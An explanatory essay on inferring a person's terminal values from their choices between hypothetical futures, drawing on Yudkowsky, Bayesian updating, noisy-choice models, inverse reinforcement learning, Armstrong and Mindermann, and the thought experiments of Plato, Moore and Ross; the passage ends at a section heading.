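# Using choices between possible futures to find out what a person values for its own sake

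## What is the method, and what is it meant to reveal?

One way to find out what a person values for its own sake is to describe two or more possible futures and ask which one they would bring about if they could. The question is about what they want to happen, not what they expect to happen or what they can afford. Philosophers have asked questions like this since Plato, and economists use similar ones in surveys.

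Suppose a mother must choose between two futures for her grown son, who is about to move to the other side of the world. She will never see him again in either. In the first, he has a long and happy life, but because of a mix-up she believes for the rest of her life that he died soon after he arrived. In the second, he dies soon after he arrives, but forged letters keep her believing that he is thriving. Either way, she will forget that she had a choice. Which would she choose?

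The method has three steps. First, the questioner describes futures that separate things which ordinarily go together, such as how the son is doing and how his mother thinks he is doing. Second, the person chooses between the futures, rather than predicting how she would feel in each. Third, the questioner infers what she values from her choice. If she picks the first future, she gives up decades of contentment for a fact she will never learn, and the easiest explanation is that she wants her son to be well whether or not she knows about it. If she picks the letters, she seems to care more about her peace of mind than about his life. Neither answer is proof, because she may have misunderstood the question or given the answer a decent mother is supposed to give. An answer shifts the odds between rival accounts of her values, as described by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs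 on new evidence.

### Utility belongs to outcomes

The method is meant to reveal a person's terminal values. A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something they want because they believe it leads to something else they want. In the EA Global talk *Intrinsic Values* (2018) ("intrinsic" is another word for "terminal"), Spencer Greenberg gave a rough test for terminal values, which is to ask whether we would still value the thing if it caused nothing else. When he tried it on money, a good part of the audience voted no. Money buys a car or food, which in turn bring autonomy, nourishment and pleasure.

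English uses "want" both for what a person values for its own sake and for what they value as a means. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of someone who wants to save his sister's life and also wants to give her penicillin. If he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would no longer want to give it to her, but he would still want to save her. Even so, the plain-English definition is hard to apply consistently. If saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would weep and withhold the drug, so even his wish to save her looks conditional on its consequences.

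Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, gets out of this by swapping English for a small formal model of a decision-maker. The model has a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the decision-maker prefers it, and a table of probabilities for each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action A is then

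EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O,

and the decision-maker takes the action for which this sum is highest. Let the sister's survival have utility 1 and her death utility 0, and let her chance of survival be 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without. Giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, withholding it comes to 0.3, and so her brother gives it.

In this model, utility is a property of outcomes and expected utility is a property of actions. Both are real numbers, but they measure different things. An "outcome" is everything that follows from the action, so "she recovers and then a black hole destroys the Earth" is a single outcome with its own low utility.

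A model this simple has no instrumental values, because actions lead straight to outcomes. They return when the model includes the chain of causes in between. If some state B tends to lead to C however B is reached, a planner who wants C saves effort by aiming at B. For Yudkowsky, instrumental value is only this saving of effort, and people drop it when it stops working. For example, someone who needs to get into the car to buy chocolate does not rip the door off with a steam shovel. Instrumental value can also change through belief alone. If the brother becomes convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, he will stop wanting it, even though his utility function has not changed.

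The formula also explains why the method asks about futures. An ordinary action reflects both a person's utilities, U, and their beliefs about what the action will cause, P. A man who withholds penicillin from his sister may want her dead, or he may think the drug is poison. If the question stipulates that whichever future is chosen will happen, P(O | A) is 1 for that future and 0 for every other, so the expected utility of the choice equals the utility of the future chosen. The choice then no longer depends on the respondent's beliefs about what causes what. This holds only to the extent that the description covers everything the respondent cares about, because people fill gaps in a description with guesses based on those beliefs.

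### The truck and the pills

Yudkowsky uses the model to test an old claim that all of us are ultimately selfish and care only about our own states of mind. His imagined philosopher holds that a mother who helps her son really wants to believe that he is doing well, because the belief makes her happy. If this is true of her utility function, she must be indifferent between any two futures in which her own state of mind is the same. But when she pushes her son out of the path of a truck and dies, she chooses a future in which she has no beliefs at all, including the happy belief that he is doing well.

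The philosopher falls back on saying that the mother still acted because of the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky calls this a type error, a programmer's term for giving an operation the wrong kind of object. The philosopher began with a claim about which outcomes she values, but is now describing how her action ranked when she took it. Every action the model takes ranks highest at the time, so the ranking doesn't show which future she was steering toward. A cleverer reply is that she could act only on a picture of her son alive, and the picture was in her head. Yudkowsky grants this but denies that it helps, because she was evaluating a picture of her son alive, not a picture of herself picturing it.

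The truck case settles less than it appears to, though. An egoist can reply that the mother was escaping decades of grief, and that for someone who cares only about her own states of mind, having no experiences is better than having wretched ones. The forged letters case is harder for him to explain, because there the mother spares herself grief by choosing her son's death and suffers it by choosing his life. He can still point to the bad moment she would have between choosing her son's death and forgetting that she had, but it would be odd to give that moment more weight than a lifetime of mourning. If she chooses her son's life, her choice seriously undermines the claim that she cares only about her own states of mind. It doesn't show the same about every mother, since another might take the letters.

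In a companion essay, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the joy itself. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. Stock answered that they would be so much more fun that the real thing could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, "so I'll make sure never to take them."

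Yudkowsky had conceded that the pills might work and might be more fun, so the two men were not disputing any fact. His refusal is informative because the main remaining difference between the two futures is whether anybody discovered anything. He then varies the case. He would not put himself into a holodeck (a simulated world, from *Star Trek*) even if he could take a pill to forget that it was one, so the discomfort of knowing cannot be his reason. He would mind a hidden puppet master who arranged people's lives, even if the lives came out just the same, so he cares about the world-history (the whole course of events and who did what in it) as well as the outcome. But he sees no value in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever looks. He concludes that a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it.

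All of this is one man's testimony about himself. If it is accurate, it refutes the thesis that everything anyone values reduces to happiness, because a single exception is enough. Finding out how common such values are requires asking many people, as psychologists have done with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experiences its user wants.

### Pairs, rankings and reactions

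In the simplest form of the method, a questioner describes two possible futures and asks the respondent to choose one. The questioner can also ask for a ranking of a longer list, which yields far more per sitting, since a ranking of five futures implies an answer for each of the ten pairs among them. Environmental economists, who use surveys to value things that nobody sells, have tried both. In *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, Carson and Czajkowski describe an early study that asked respondents to rank a whole set of air-pollution programmes and ran into serious statistical trouble given the techniques of the day. The field moved to choices, sometimes many of them, as in one influential study that gathered sixteen choices among three alternatives. Carson and Czajkowski also note that researchers who put a single two-way question to enough comparable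 groups can estimate anything the elaborate formats can, without the order of the questions affecting the answers. This helps in studying a population, but it is little help in learning the values of one person, who has to answer all the questions herself.

The questioner can also have the person imagine a future vividly and notice their reaction, without asking for a verdict. Joe Carlsmith does this in *Wholehearted Choices and "Morality as Taxes"*. He pictures himself setting off on an autumn walk that he has looked forward to all week. He notices a commotion by the distant river but keeps going because the light is fading. Later he learns that a man drowned there under a piece of machinery. Five people, including the man's wife and son, had not been strong enough to lift it, and one more might have been enough. Carlsmith imagines this scene in detail, then imagines a world in which somebody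 arrives in time. He feels regret more than guilt, and wishes he could go back and create the world in which he misses a beautiful walk and the man lives.

Carlsmith prefers this case to the famous one it is modeled on, in which the philosopher Peter Singer has a passer-by ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, because Singer's version makes people think about their obligations and get defensive. He thinks regret is closer to what a person cares about. He reports a felt pull, the attraction a person feels when imagining a future, which depends on how they imagine it. One reader of the essay agreed about the single walk but felt the pull reverse when imagining a life in which every walk leads to another person who needs rescuing.

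### Why not just watch what people do?

People commit to nothing by saying which imaginary future they prefer, so it might seem better to infer their values from how they live. Economists call this approach revealed preference. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without any appeal to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists did not go that far, but they still derive preferences from observed choices. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if they ever choose X when they could have had Y.

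One difficulty is that a choice can reflect both a person's values (U) and their beliefs (P). Someone who takes one piece of candy over another probably just prefers it. But someone who chooses a university degree is acting on many beliefs about what it will lead to, so an observer who doesn't know those beliefs can't infer the person's values from the choice.

The observer also doesn't always know how the chooser sees the options. The encyclopedia gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Someone who records only the fruit will think she is inconsistent, when she is politely avoiding taking the last piece. In *Consequentialism & Corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes describes a customer who keeps paying to exchange one pizza for another until he is back to the first. If he cares which pizza he eats,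 he is wasting money. If he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, he is getting something he wants for his money. His behaviour is the same in both cases, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask whether he would be as happy with a future in which the pizzas changed without the waiter having to move.

Behaviour also can't reveal people's preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which lottery prize they win or how Paradise is laid out. In a more ordinary example from Resources' *How People Value What Nature Provides*, few people have seen a manatee or a bald eagle up close, yet many want their habitats to survive. Donations to conservation groups reveal some of this, but only for the small minority who donate, so economists ask people directly. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska, a survey team presented Americans with a plan for preventing another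 such spill, at randomly assigned prices. Carson and Czajkowski report that the team estimated the population would pay about three billion dollars for the plan.

People may pay to protect something they never use without valuing it for its own sake. Economists call the value they place on it nonuse value, which often includes the wish to pass the thing on to one's heirs. A respondent who wants clean water for her grandchildren and one who wants it for the sake of the otters may name the same sum. To tell their motives apart, one would have to offer them a future with the otters but no grandchildren.

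We can treat a person's answers to such questions either as verbal behaviour, which needs explaining like any other behaviour, or as reports from someone with privileged access to her own mind. The method can work with either view, but the second requires a good deal of trust in people's knowledge of themselves.

### Protarchus and the oyster

The method has no clear inventor and no settled name. The oldest clearly related example is a passage in Plato's *Philebus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925) that scholars such as O'Reilly (2019) call the Trial of Lives. Socrates wants to know whether the good is pleasure or wisdom. He imagines a life of pleasure without wisdom and a life of wisdom without pleasure, and proposes to test them by asking his companion Protarchus which he would be willing to live.

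Protarchus at first accepts the life of pleasure and says he would need nothing more. Socrates replies that without memory Protarchus could not recall his enjoyment, without judgement he could not tell that he was enjoying himself, and without calculation he could not look forward to enjoying himself later. Socrates compares this to the life of an oyster, which leaves Protarchus speechless. Protarchus also turns down the life of pure mind, and says that everyone would prefer a mixture of the two. Socrates concludes that neither pleasure nor wisdom is the good, because the good would have to be sufficient by itself.

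In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates already separates things that normally come together and appeals to choice. But Protarchus chooses among lives for himself, while the later method uses choices between whole futures. Socrates is also looking for the good as such, so he needs Protarchus to speak for all mankind. Someone who only wanted to know what Protarchus valued would not need him to speak for anyone else, but would still have to decide how to interpret his first answer, because he cheerfully accepted a life he did not yet understand.

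Later versions of the method each drop some of these features. G. E. Moore compared entire worlds in 1903, though he too was asking what is good in itself. In 1943, Howard Bowen proposed surveys to value what he called social goods, which meant asking what particular people want. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay explicitly addresses terminal values. He observes that someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to see that reducing crime is itself a means to human lives and happiness, and that an opponent may share all of these values but also care about freedom, as an end or as a means to something further. People can't directly inspect the whole network of their values. Yudkowsky calls the project of uncovering it "cognitive archaeology" and writes that dilemmas of the form "Would you do X if Y" can often show where a value comes from, though he expects some to mislead.

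## How does an answer count as evidence about values?

Suppose Ruth has to choose between two futures for her country. In one, a large wilderness in the far north survives, though nobody visits it. In the other, mining companies dig it up and everyone becomes slightly richer. She chooses the wilderness. She may value nature for its own sake. Or she may value it only for its use and have some use in mind, perhaps because she imagines that hikers will get there eventually or would like people to know that she saved it.

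Using Bayes' rule, the questioner can work out how far her answer should shift the odds between these explanations:

P(V | answer) ∝ P(V) × P(answer | V)

V is a hypothesis about her values. P(V) is its prior, the probability that the questioner gave it before she answered. P(answer | V) is the likelihood, the probability that she would give this answer if V were true. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The questioner multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

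Suppose the two hypotheses, "values nature itself" and "values nature for its use", each start with probability 0.5. Suppose also that someone who values nature itself would choose the wilderness with probability 0.9, and someone who values nature for its use would choose it with probability 0.3. (All the numbers about Ruth are invented.) The products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which sum to 0.60. Ruth's choice of the wilderness therefore raises the probability that she values nature itself from 0.5 to 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

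The size of the shift depends on the ratio of the likelihoods, which here is 3 to 1. If people who value nature for its use also chose the wilderness nine times out of ten, the questioner would learn nothing from Ruth's answer. If she had taken the money, the likelihoods would have been 0.1 and 0.7, and the probability that she values nature itself would have dropped to 0.125. That would have been stronger evidence than choosing the wilderness, because people who value nature itself rarely take the money, while people who value it for its use fairly often choose the wilderness.

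The conclusion also depends on the prior. A questioner who had thought it only 10% likely that Ruth values nature itself would now think it 25% likely. Priors can come from what the questioner knows about a person. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper named Ben who picks up a can of anchovies. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. If we know that he hates anchovies, we can conclude that he probably made a mistake. Priors can also come from what people generally care about. De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that almost everybody values, such as health.

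### Choice noise

The likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.3 have to come from somewhere. Researchers often calculate them from a formula for noisy choice. When a person chooses between futures A and B,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u(A) − u(B)))),

where u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two futures for that person, exp is the exponential function, and b measures how closely the person's choices follow their utilities. A higher b means less choice noise.

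If b is 0, the formula gives 1/2 whatever the utilities are, so the person chooses at random. As b grows, the probability that they choose the future with the higher utility approaches 1, even when the difference is small. For values of b in between, they make more mistakes when the two futures are close in utility than when they are far apart.

To get Ruth's numbers, set b to 1. If she values nature itself, let the wilderness be 2.2 units of utility better than the money, which gives a probability of 0.9. If she values nature for its use, let the wilderness be 0.85 units worse, which gives 0.3. The table keeps these utilities and changes only b.

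| b | Chance she chooses the wilderness if she values nature itself | Chance she chooses it if she values nature for its use | Probability that she values nature itself, once she has chosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Depending on b, the same answer ranges from worthless as evidence (the top row of the table) to nearly conclusive (the bottom row). A questioner who assumes that b is 2 when it is really 0.5 will be far too confident about what Ruth values. More answers from her will not separate b from her utilities, because the formula contains only the product of b and the difference in utility. If we double b and halve all her utilities, every probability stays the same.

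Researchers give different reasons for using this formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it for a person who settles for options that are good enough, falling short of the best by some average amount, when the observer assumes nothing else about them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another derivation, in which people have to spend energy to find out which option is best. Economists have a third, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain. Someone who always maximises their utility has no reason to choose at random. So economists assume that the chooser knows things that the observer doesn't, and that the choice only looks random from outside. (The Thurstonian model, an older relative from psychology, assumes noise with a bell-curve distribution instead.)

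If the noise in Ruth's answer is carelessness, she may answer differently tomorrow. If it comes from something the questioner doesn't know about, such as her father's ashes being scattered in the wilderness, it is part of what she values and will affect her answer tomorrow too.

### Asking a second question

The questioner can get better evidence by removing Ruth's other possible reasons for choosing the wilderness. In a new pair of futures, one has a wilderness that nobody will ever be able to enter or know that Ruth saved, and the other again has a slightly richer country. Suppose that someone who values nature itself would still choose the wilderness with probability 0.8, a little less than before because the question is stranger and easier to misread. Someone who values nature for its use no longer has their main reasons for choosing it, so suppose their probability is 0.1. It shouldn't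 be zero, because such a person might still want to impress the questioner.

The probability of 0.75 from the first question becomes the prior for the second. If Ruth chooses the wilderness again, the products are 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and the probability that she values nature itself rises to 0.60/0.625 = 0.96. If she takes the money instead, the products are 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and the probability falls to 0.15/0.375 = 0.40.

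Before asking, the questioner should assign a probability of 0.625 to Ruth choosing the wilderness, the sum of the products for that answer. The average of the two possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, is 0.625 × 0.96 + 0.375 × 0.40 = 0.75, the questioner's starting probability. This holds for every question, so if one answer would count in favour of a hypothesis, the other has to count against it. A questioner who would take either answer as support has made a mistake.

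Asking Ruth the same question five times in a row could not establish what she values, because her repeated answers would not be independent evidence. If they were, each further choice of the wilderness would multiply the odds by 3, so a second would bring the probability to 0.90 and a fifth to more than 0.99.

Ruth's answers to the same question are not independent, so the 0.3 does not apply afresh each time she is asked. Suppose that three in ten of the people who value nature for its use always imagine hikers and always choose the wilderness, while the other seven never do. Suppose also that nine in ten of the people who value nature itself always choose it, and the rest never do. Once Ruth has chosen the wilderness, she is certain to choose it again under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio for each repeated answer is then 1 to 1, and the probability that she values nature itself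 stays at 0.75 however often the questioner asks. In practice people also slip at random, so asking again helps a little by catching the slips.

Roboticists have run into the same problem when predicting what people will do. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a person who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. The standard noisy-choice model, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, treats each day's choice as independent, so it still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that people choose a whole way of behaving, with better ones more likely, and then mostly stick to it. After four days, their model predicts route A. In tests on people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, it predicted the players' moves far more accurately than the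 standard model did.

The jump from 0.75 to 0.96 also relied on independence, this time between Ruth's answers to two different questions. The second question changes the reasons she might have for choosing the wilderness, which makes independence more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. She might choose the wilderness again to look consistent. If that motive makes people who value nature for its use choose it the second time with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, Ruth's second answer raises the probability from 0.75 to only 0.89.

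Jeon and colleagues' general rule is to choose the next question with the greatest expected information gain. This is the average amount by which the answer would reduce the questioner's uncertainty. It is usually measured in bits, and one bit is the amount we learn from the result of a fair coin toss. For Ruth, the question about the sealed wilderness has an expected gain of 0.30 bits. Repeating the original question would have an expected gain of 0.24 bits if her answers were independent, and close to zero if they were not.

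### From experts to dictator games

Researchers in artificial intelligence developed much of this approach so that machines could learn what to aim for by watching an expert, which they call inverse reinforcement learning. The machine works backwards from the expert's actions to a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations much as a utility function does. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir pointed out that the actions rarely contain enough information to single out one reward function. In their example, someone keeps returning to a spot from which chance may carry them to either of two other places or leave them where they are. Any of the three could be their goal. Ramachandran and Amir therefore started with a prior over reward functions and updated it with each action, using an exponential formula for the likelihood with a parameter that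 has the same role as b.

In tests on simulated experts, their method recovered the true rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm that returned a single answer. They multiplied the likelihoods of separate actions, reasoning that the expert follows a fixed policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). But the actions are independent only if the observer knows what policy a given reward function would lead to, including any habits. Otherwise, an observer who sees the expert take route A on Monday learns something about which route the expert will take on Tuesday.

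Jeon and colleagues extended the idea from expert demonstrations to many other kinds of behaviour, under the name "reward-rational choice". The observer needs to know which options the person was choosing between and what each would lead to. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so they presumably prefer the robot stopping to whatever it was about to do. An untrodden carpet suggests people have been walking around it. Jeon and colleagues even treat a reward function an engineer wrote by hand as evidence of what the engineer wanted, instead of taking it literally.

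In most of these cases the observer has to guess what the options were, but a questioner who describes two futures knows them. For a direct comparison like this, Jeon and colleagues' model reduces to the noisy-choice formula above. However, a comparison is informative only about the ways the two options differ. In their example, a robot can reach its goal either across a rug or around it. If a person prefers the path around the rug, the robot learns something about rugs but nothing about the goal, since both paths end there. Similarly, Ruth's answers reveal something about how she weighs wilderness against a little money, but nothing about how she would weigh it against a hospital. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative kind of evidence early on, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

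Later work has applied the approach to larger problems with much the same assumptions. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) describe their method as the first Bayesian one of this kind to learn from raw pixels, including those of two Atari games. They still use the Boltzmann formula and treat the expert's actions as independent given the values of the available actions. Rawat and Rust show that economists who study sequences of choices developed closely related mathematics on their own, and that both fields share the basic problem that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

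One recent study is closer to Ruth's case because it involved people choosing between described outcomes. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) used dictator games, in which one player chooses between two ways of paying both players and the other has no say. Participants played the games and also predicted what others would choose. Stanley and colleagues modelled these predictions with Bayes' rule and the noisy-choice formula, treating motives such as self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt as matters of degree. Their model captured the predictions better than the non-Bayesian models they tried, and better than more than 15,000 models that sorted people into types. The two hypotheses about Ruth also sort her into types. She more likely values nature itself to some degree, and a fuller analysis would estimate how much.

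Stanley and colleagues also show how an inference can go wrong when the right explanation isn't among those considered. In the usual dictator game, one player divides a fixed sum with another, so a richer player who gives money away also narrows the gap between them. A researcher can't tell whether the giver is generous or dislikes inequality. If the utility function has no term for altruism, concern for the other player will look like dislike of inequality. To separate these motives, they varied both players' payoffs independently and compared 526 possible utility functions. In the function they chose, most people put positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own.

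Ruth may also have a motive that isn't on the questioner's list. Suppose she cares little about nature but detests mining companies. She would then choose the wilderness in both questions about as often as someone who values nature itself. If the questioner had given this hypothesis a prior of 0.2 and the original two 0.4 each, Ruth's two answers would raise the probability that she values nature itself to only 0.65, not 0.96. Further questions would help only if they distinguished between the two motives, for instance by having an earthquake, rather than a mine, destroy the wilderness.

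Values that usually go together in the available options are harder to separate. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) tried to learn how much weight simulated travellers gave to different values when choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. They found that correlations among the values complicated the task. If the safest road is nearly always the quickest too, a traveller's choices give little evidence about whether safety or speed matters more to them. Unlike someone watching traffic, a questioner can break such correlations by inventing futures in which the values don't go together.

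### Opposite values, same answers

How much a questioner can learn also depends on what they assume about how people make mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film fan who tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. An observer who assumes only that the person's choices become nearly as good as possible on average can learn which option is best for that person, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover how much better it is. An observer who assumes that the person comes to follow the noisy-choice formula, with a known b, can recover the relative utilities too, because people who follow the formula make small mistakes more often than large ones, and so the frequency of a mistake shows how large it is.

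Both assumptions take for granted that people tend to choose what they value. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could conclude without taking this for granted. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

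Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If we give the opposite planner the opposite reward function, the minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

A person who wants the reverse of everything, and who always acts against what they want, behaves exactly like the person we started with. The same is true in the noisy-choice formula if b can be negative, because reversing the sign of b and of every utility leaves the product b(u(A) − u(B)) unchanged. Ruth chooses the wilderness with probability 0.9 if she loves it and b is 1, and also if she loathes it just as much and b is −1. The probabilities are also the same for every other question, so no number of answers can shift the odds between these two accounts of her.

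Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour, since a person's choices might not depend on what they want. Gathering more observations doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't narrow down the explanations of a person's behavior by preferring simpler ones, as scientists usually do. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Turning an explanation into its opposite takes only a pair of minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length. Some of the shortest programs describe absurd people, such as one who wants nothing and happens to act this way, or one whose only wish at each moment is to do what they are doing. They argue that the explanation we would find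 reasonable is longer than these, because it has to describe human biases in detail. They don't prove this, and it is difficult to see how they could without first defining "reasonable", but opposite explanations would be almost equally simple even if they were wrong about this.

To break the tie, the observer needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that no amount of observation can supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is that b is greater than 0, which means that people choose what they value more often than not. We make such assumptions about each other all the time, and our judgements often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that we share these assumptions.

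Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Only one hand could beat hers, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better cards. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice we could find out by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand. A choice between futures works similarly because it stipulates what will happen, so her answer doesn't depend on her beliefs about the cards. Even this test assumes that Alice picks the ending she wants when she knows how the hand will end.

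Most people would readily accept that b is greater than 0, since nobody seriously suspects Ruth of wanting the opposite of everything she chooses. But this assumption doesn't rule out milder errors, which are a more realistic worry. Someone who values nature for its use might usually choose what she values, but always side with the wilderness when the question is abstract. She would give the same two answers as someone who values nature for its own sake. The assumption also doesn't rule out someone who favours whatever already exists (status quo bias). To tell these people apart, the questioner has to know something about how people err on questions of this kind.

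Some of that knowledge can come from the choices themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who estimated people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. This works only for biases the researchers have thought to include. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls for richer models that also represent the reasons on which people act. The questioner could also ask Ruth why she chose the wilderness. Her explanation would be further evidence, but the questioner would have to judge how likely she would be to give it if she valued nature only for its use.

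## Can the choice separate what is valued for itself from what is valued as a means?

Even if the questioner is certain that Ruth answered carefully and honestly, her choice only ranks one whole country above another. Her terminal values concern particular features of a country, and the one with the wilderness has wolves, clean rivers, fewer miners, and a government that has left something alone. The questioner therefore faces an attribution problem, which is to work out which of these features mattered to her, and whether they mattered in themselves or for what she expected them to bring.

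### Emptying the universe

G. E. Moore tried to solve the problem with his isolation test. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he proposes to judge whether a thing has intrinsic value by imagining it "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would still be good. To compare two things, we imagine each of them alone.

One purpose of the test is to expose things that seem good in themselves only because we can't do without them. Moore thinks freedom, for example, has no value of its own, although perhaps nothing very good can exist in our world without it. A universe that contained only freedom would have nobody in it to be free.

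Moore's best-known comparison comes in an earlier chapter, *Hedonism*, where he answers the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick had written that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings. Moore replies that he does think it rational. He imagines one world with everything we most admire on this earth, its mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, in perfect proportion, and another that is one heap of filth. No human being has ever seen either world or ever could. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world exist, and that if we could achieve nothing greater, we would have a duty to produce it.

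Moore admits that nobody will face this choice, and that in any real one the effects on conscious beings should come first. In *The Ideal* he goes further and agrees with Sidgwick that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with someone's consciousness of beauty. But even a small value is enough for his argument against Sidgwick, who had excluded everything outside human existence from the ultimate end.

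Moore's comparison of a beautiful world with a filthy one leaves out anyone who could benefit from either, so nobody who chooses the beautiful world can be choosing it for the sake of such people. But the person choosing still has to imagine both worlds, and mountains are more pleasant to think about than filth. A sceptic can suspect that Moore preferred the beautiful world for that reason.

### Changing one thing at a time

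Many things can't exist alone. Virtue, for example, requires people. W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, relied heavily on Moore's test, but his argument about virtue compares two inhabited worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he asks us to imagine two worlds with the same amount of pleasure, one where people act from good motives and one where they act from bad ones. Ross thinks the virtuous world is better, and since the amount of pleasure is the same, he concludes that virtue is good in itself.

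Ross's two worlds are a matched pair, meaning that they differ in one feature and are alike in everything else the questioner can think of. If the respondent prefers one of them, the feature that differs should be the reason. Moore uses the same technique in *The Ideal* when he compares three people who contemplate the same beautiful qualities and feel the same emotion. One correctly believes that what he sees is real, another mistakenly believes it, and the third has no belief about it. If their states of mind differ in value, the belief or its truth must account for the difference.

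Respondents don't always accept that everything else is equal, though. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for its own sake, can reply to Ross that virtuous people usually produce more pleasure than vicious ones, so anyone who prefers the virtuous world may just expect life there to be more pleasant. Ross points out that some pain comes from natural causes, and he supposes that the virtuous world has far more disease, which cancels out the extra pleasure its people create. The encyclopedia entry calls this a good response but raises a possible reply. Virtuous people are more likely to find a cure, nurse the sick with sympathy and keep their society together, so their world may still have more pleasure in the long run.

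People who have spent their lives seeing kindness make things better probably don't work out its effects again for each imaginary world. They already think well of kindness, partly because of its usual effects, and telling them to ignore those effects may not change how they feel about it.

Matched pairs are especially vulnerable to a respondent's unstated expectations, because when everything else is equal, a tiny difference can decide the choice. Suppose each world is said to contain 100 units of pleasure. A respondent who cares only about pleasure, but can't help expecting 101 in the virtuous world, will choose it just as Ross does. The questioner can guard against this by making the worlds unequal. If the vicious world has 110 units, this respondent switches to it, while someone for whom virtue is worth 20 units of pleasure stays with the virtuous world. But someone for whom virtue is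 worth only 5 units also switches, and so looks like a hedonist. The questioner can also stipulate that a comet destroys both worlds on the same day, so that the respondent doesn't expect virtue to bring later benefits, such as the discovery of a cure.

Unequal pairs also measure how much a feature matters, which equal pairs can't. Ross claimed that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. According to the encyclopedia, this would make a world full of pain better than a world full of pleasure if the happier world contained one more minor sin. Someone could agree with Ross about his equal worlds and still find this conclusion absurd.

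Moore and Ross were trying to discover what is good, rather than what a particular person values. Ross settled on four good things: virtue, pleasure, the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, and knowledge. Moore argues in *Intrinsic Value*, a chapter of his later book *Ethics* (1912), that to call an action right is not to say that anyone has any attitude towards it, and he takes the same view of calling something intrinsically good. So even if everybody preferred the beautiful world, that would not prove it was better. Moore and Sidgwick can't both be right about the good, but each could be right about what he valued. If Ruth didn't care whether the unseen world was beautiful or filthy, Moore would tell her she was mistaken, while a questioner who only wanted to know her values would write down her answer.

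### Four worlds

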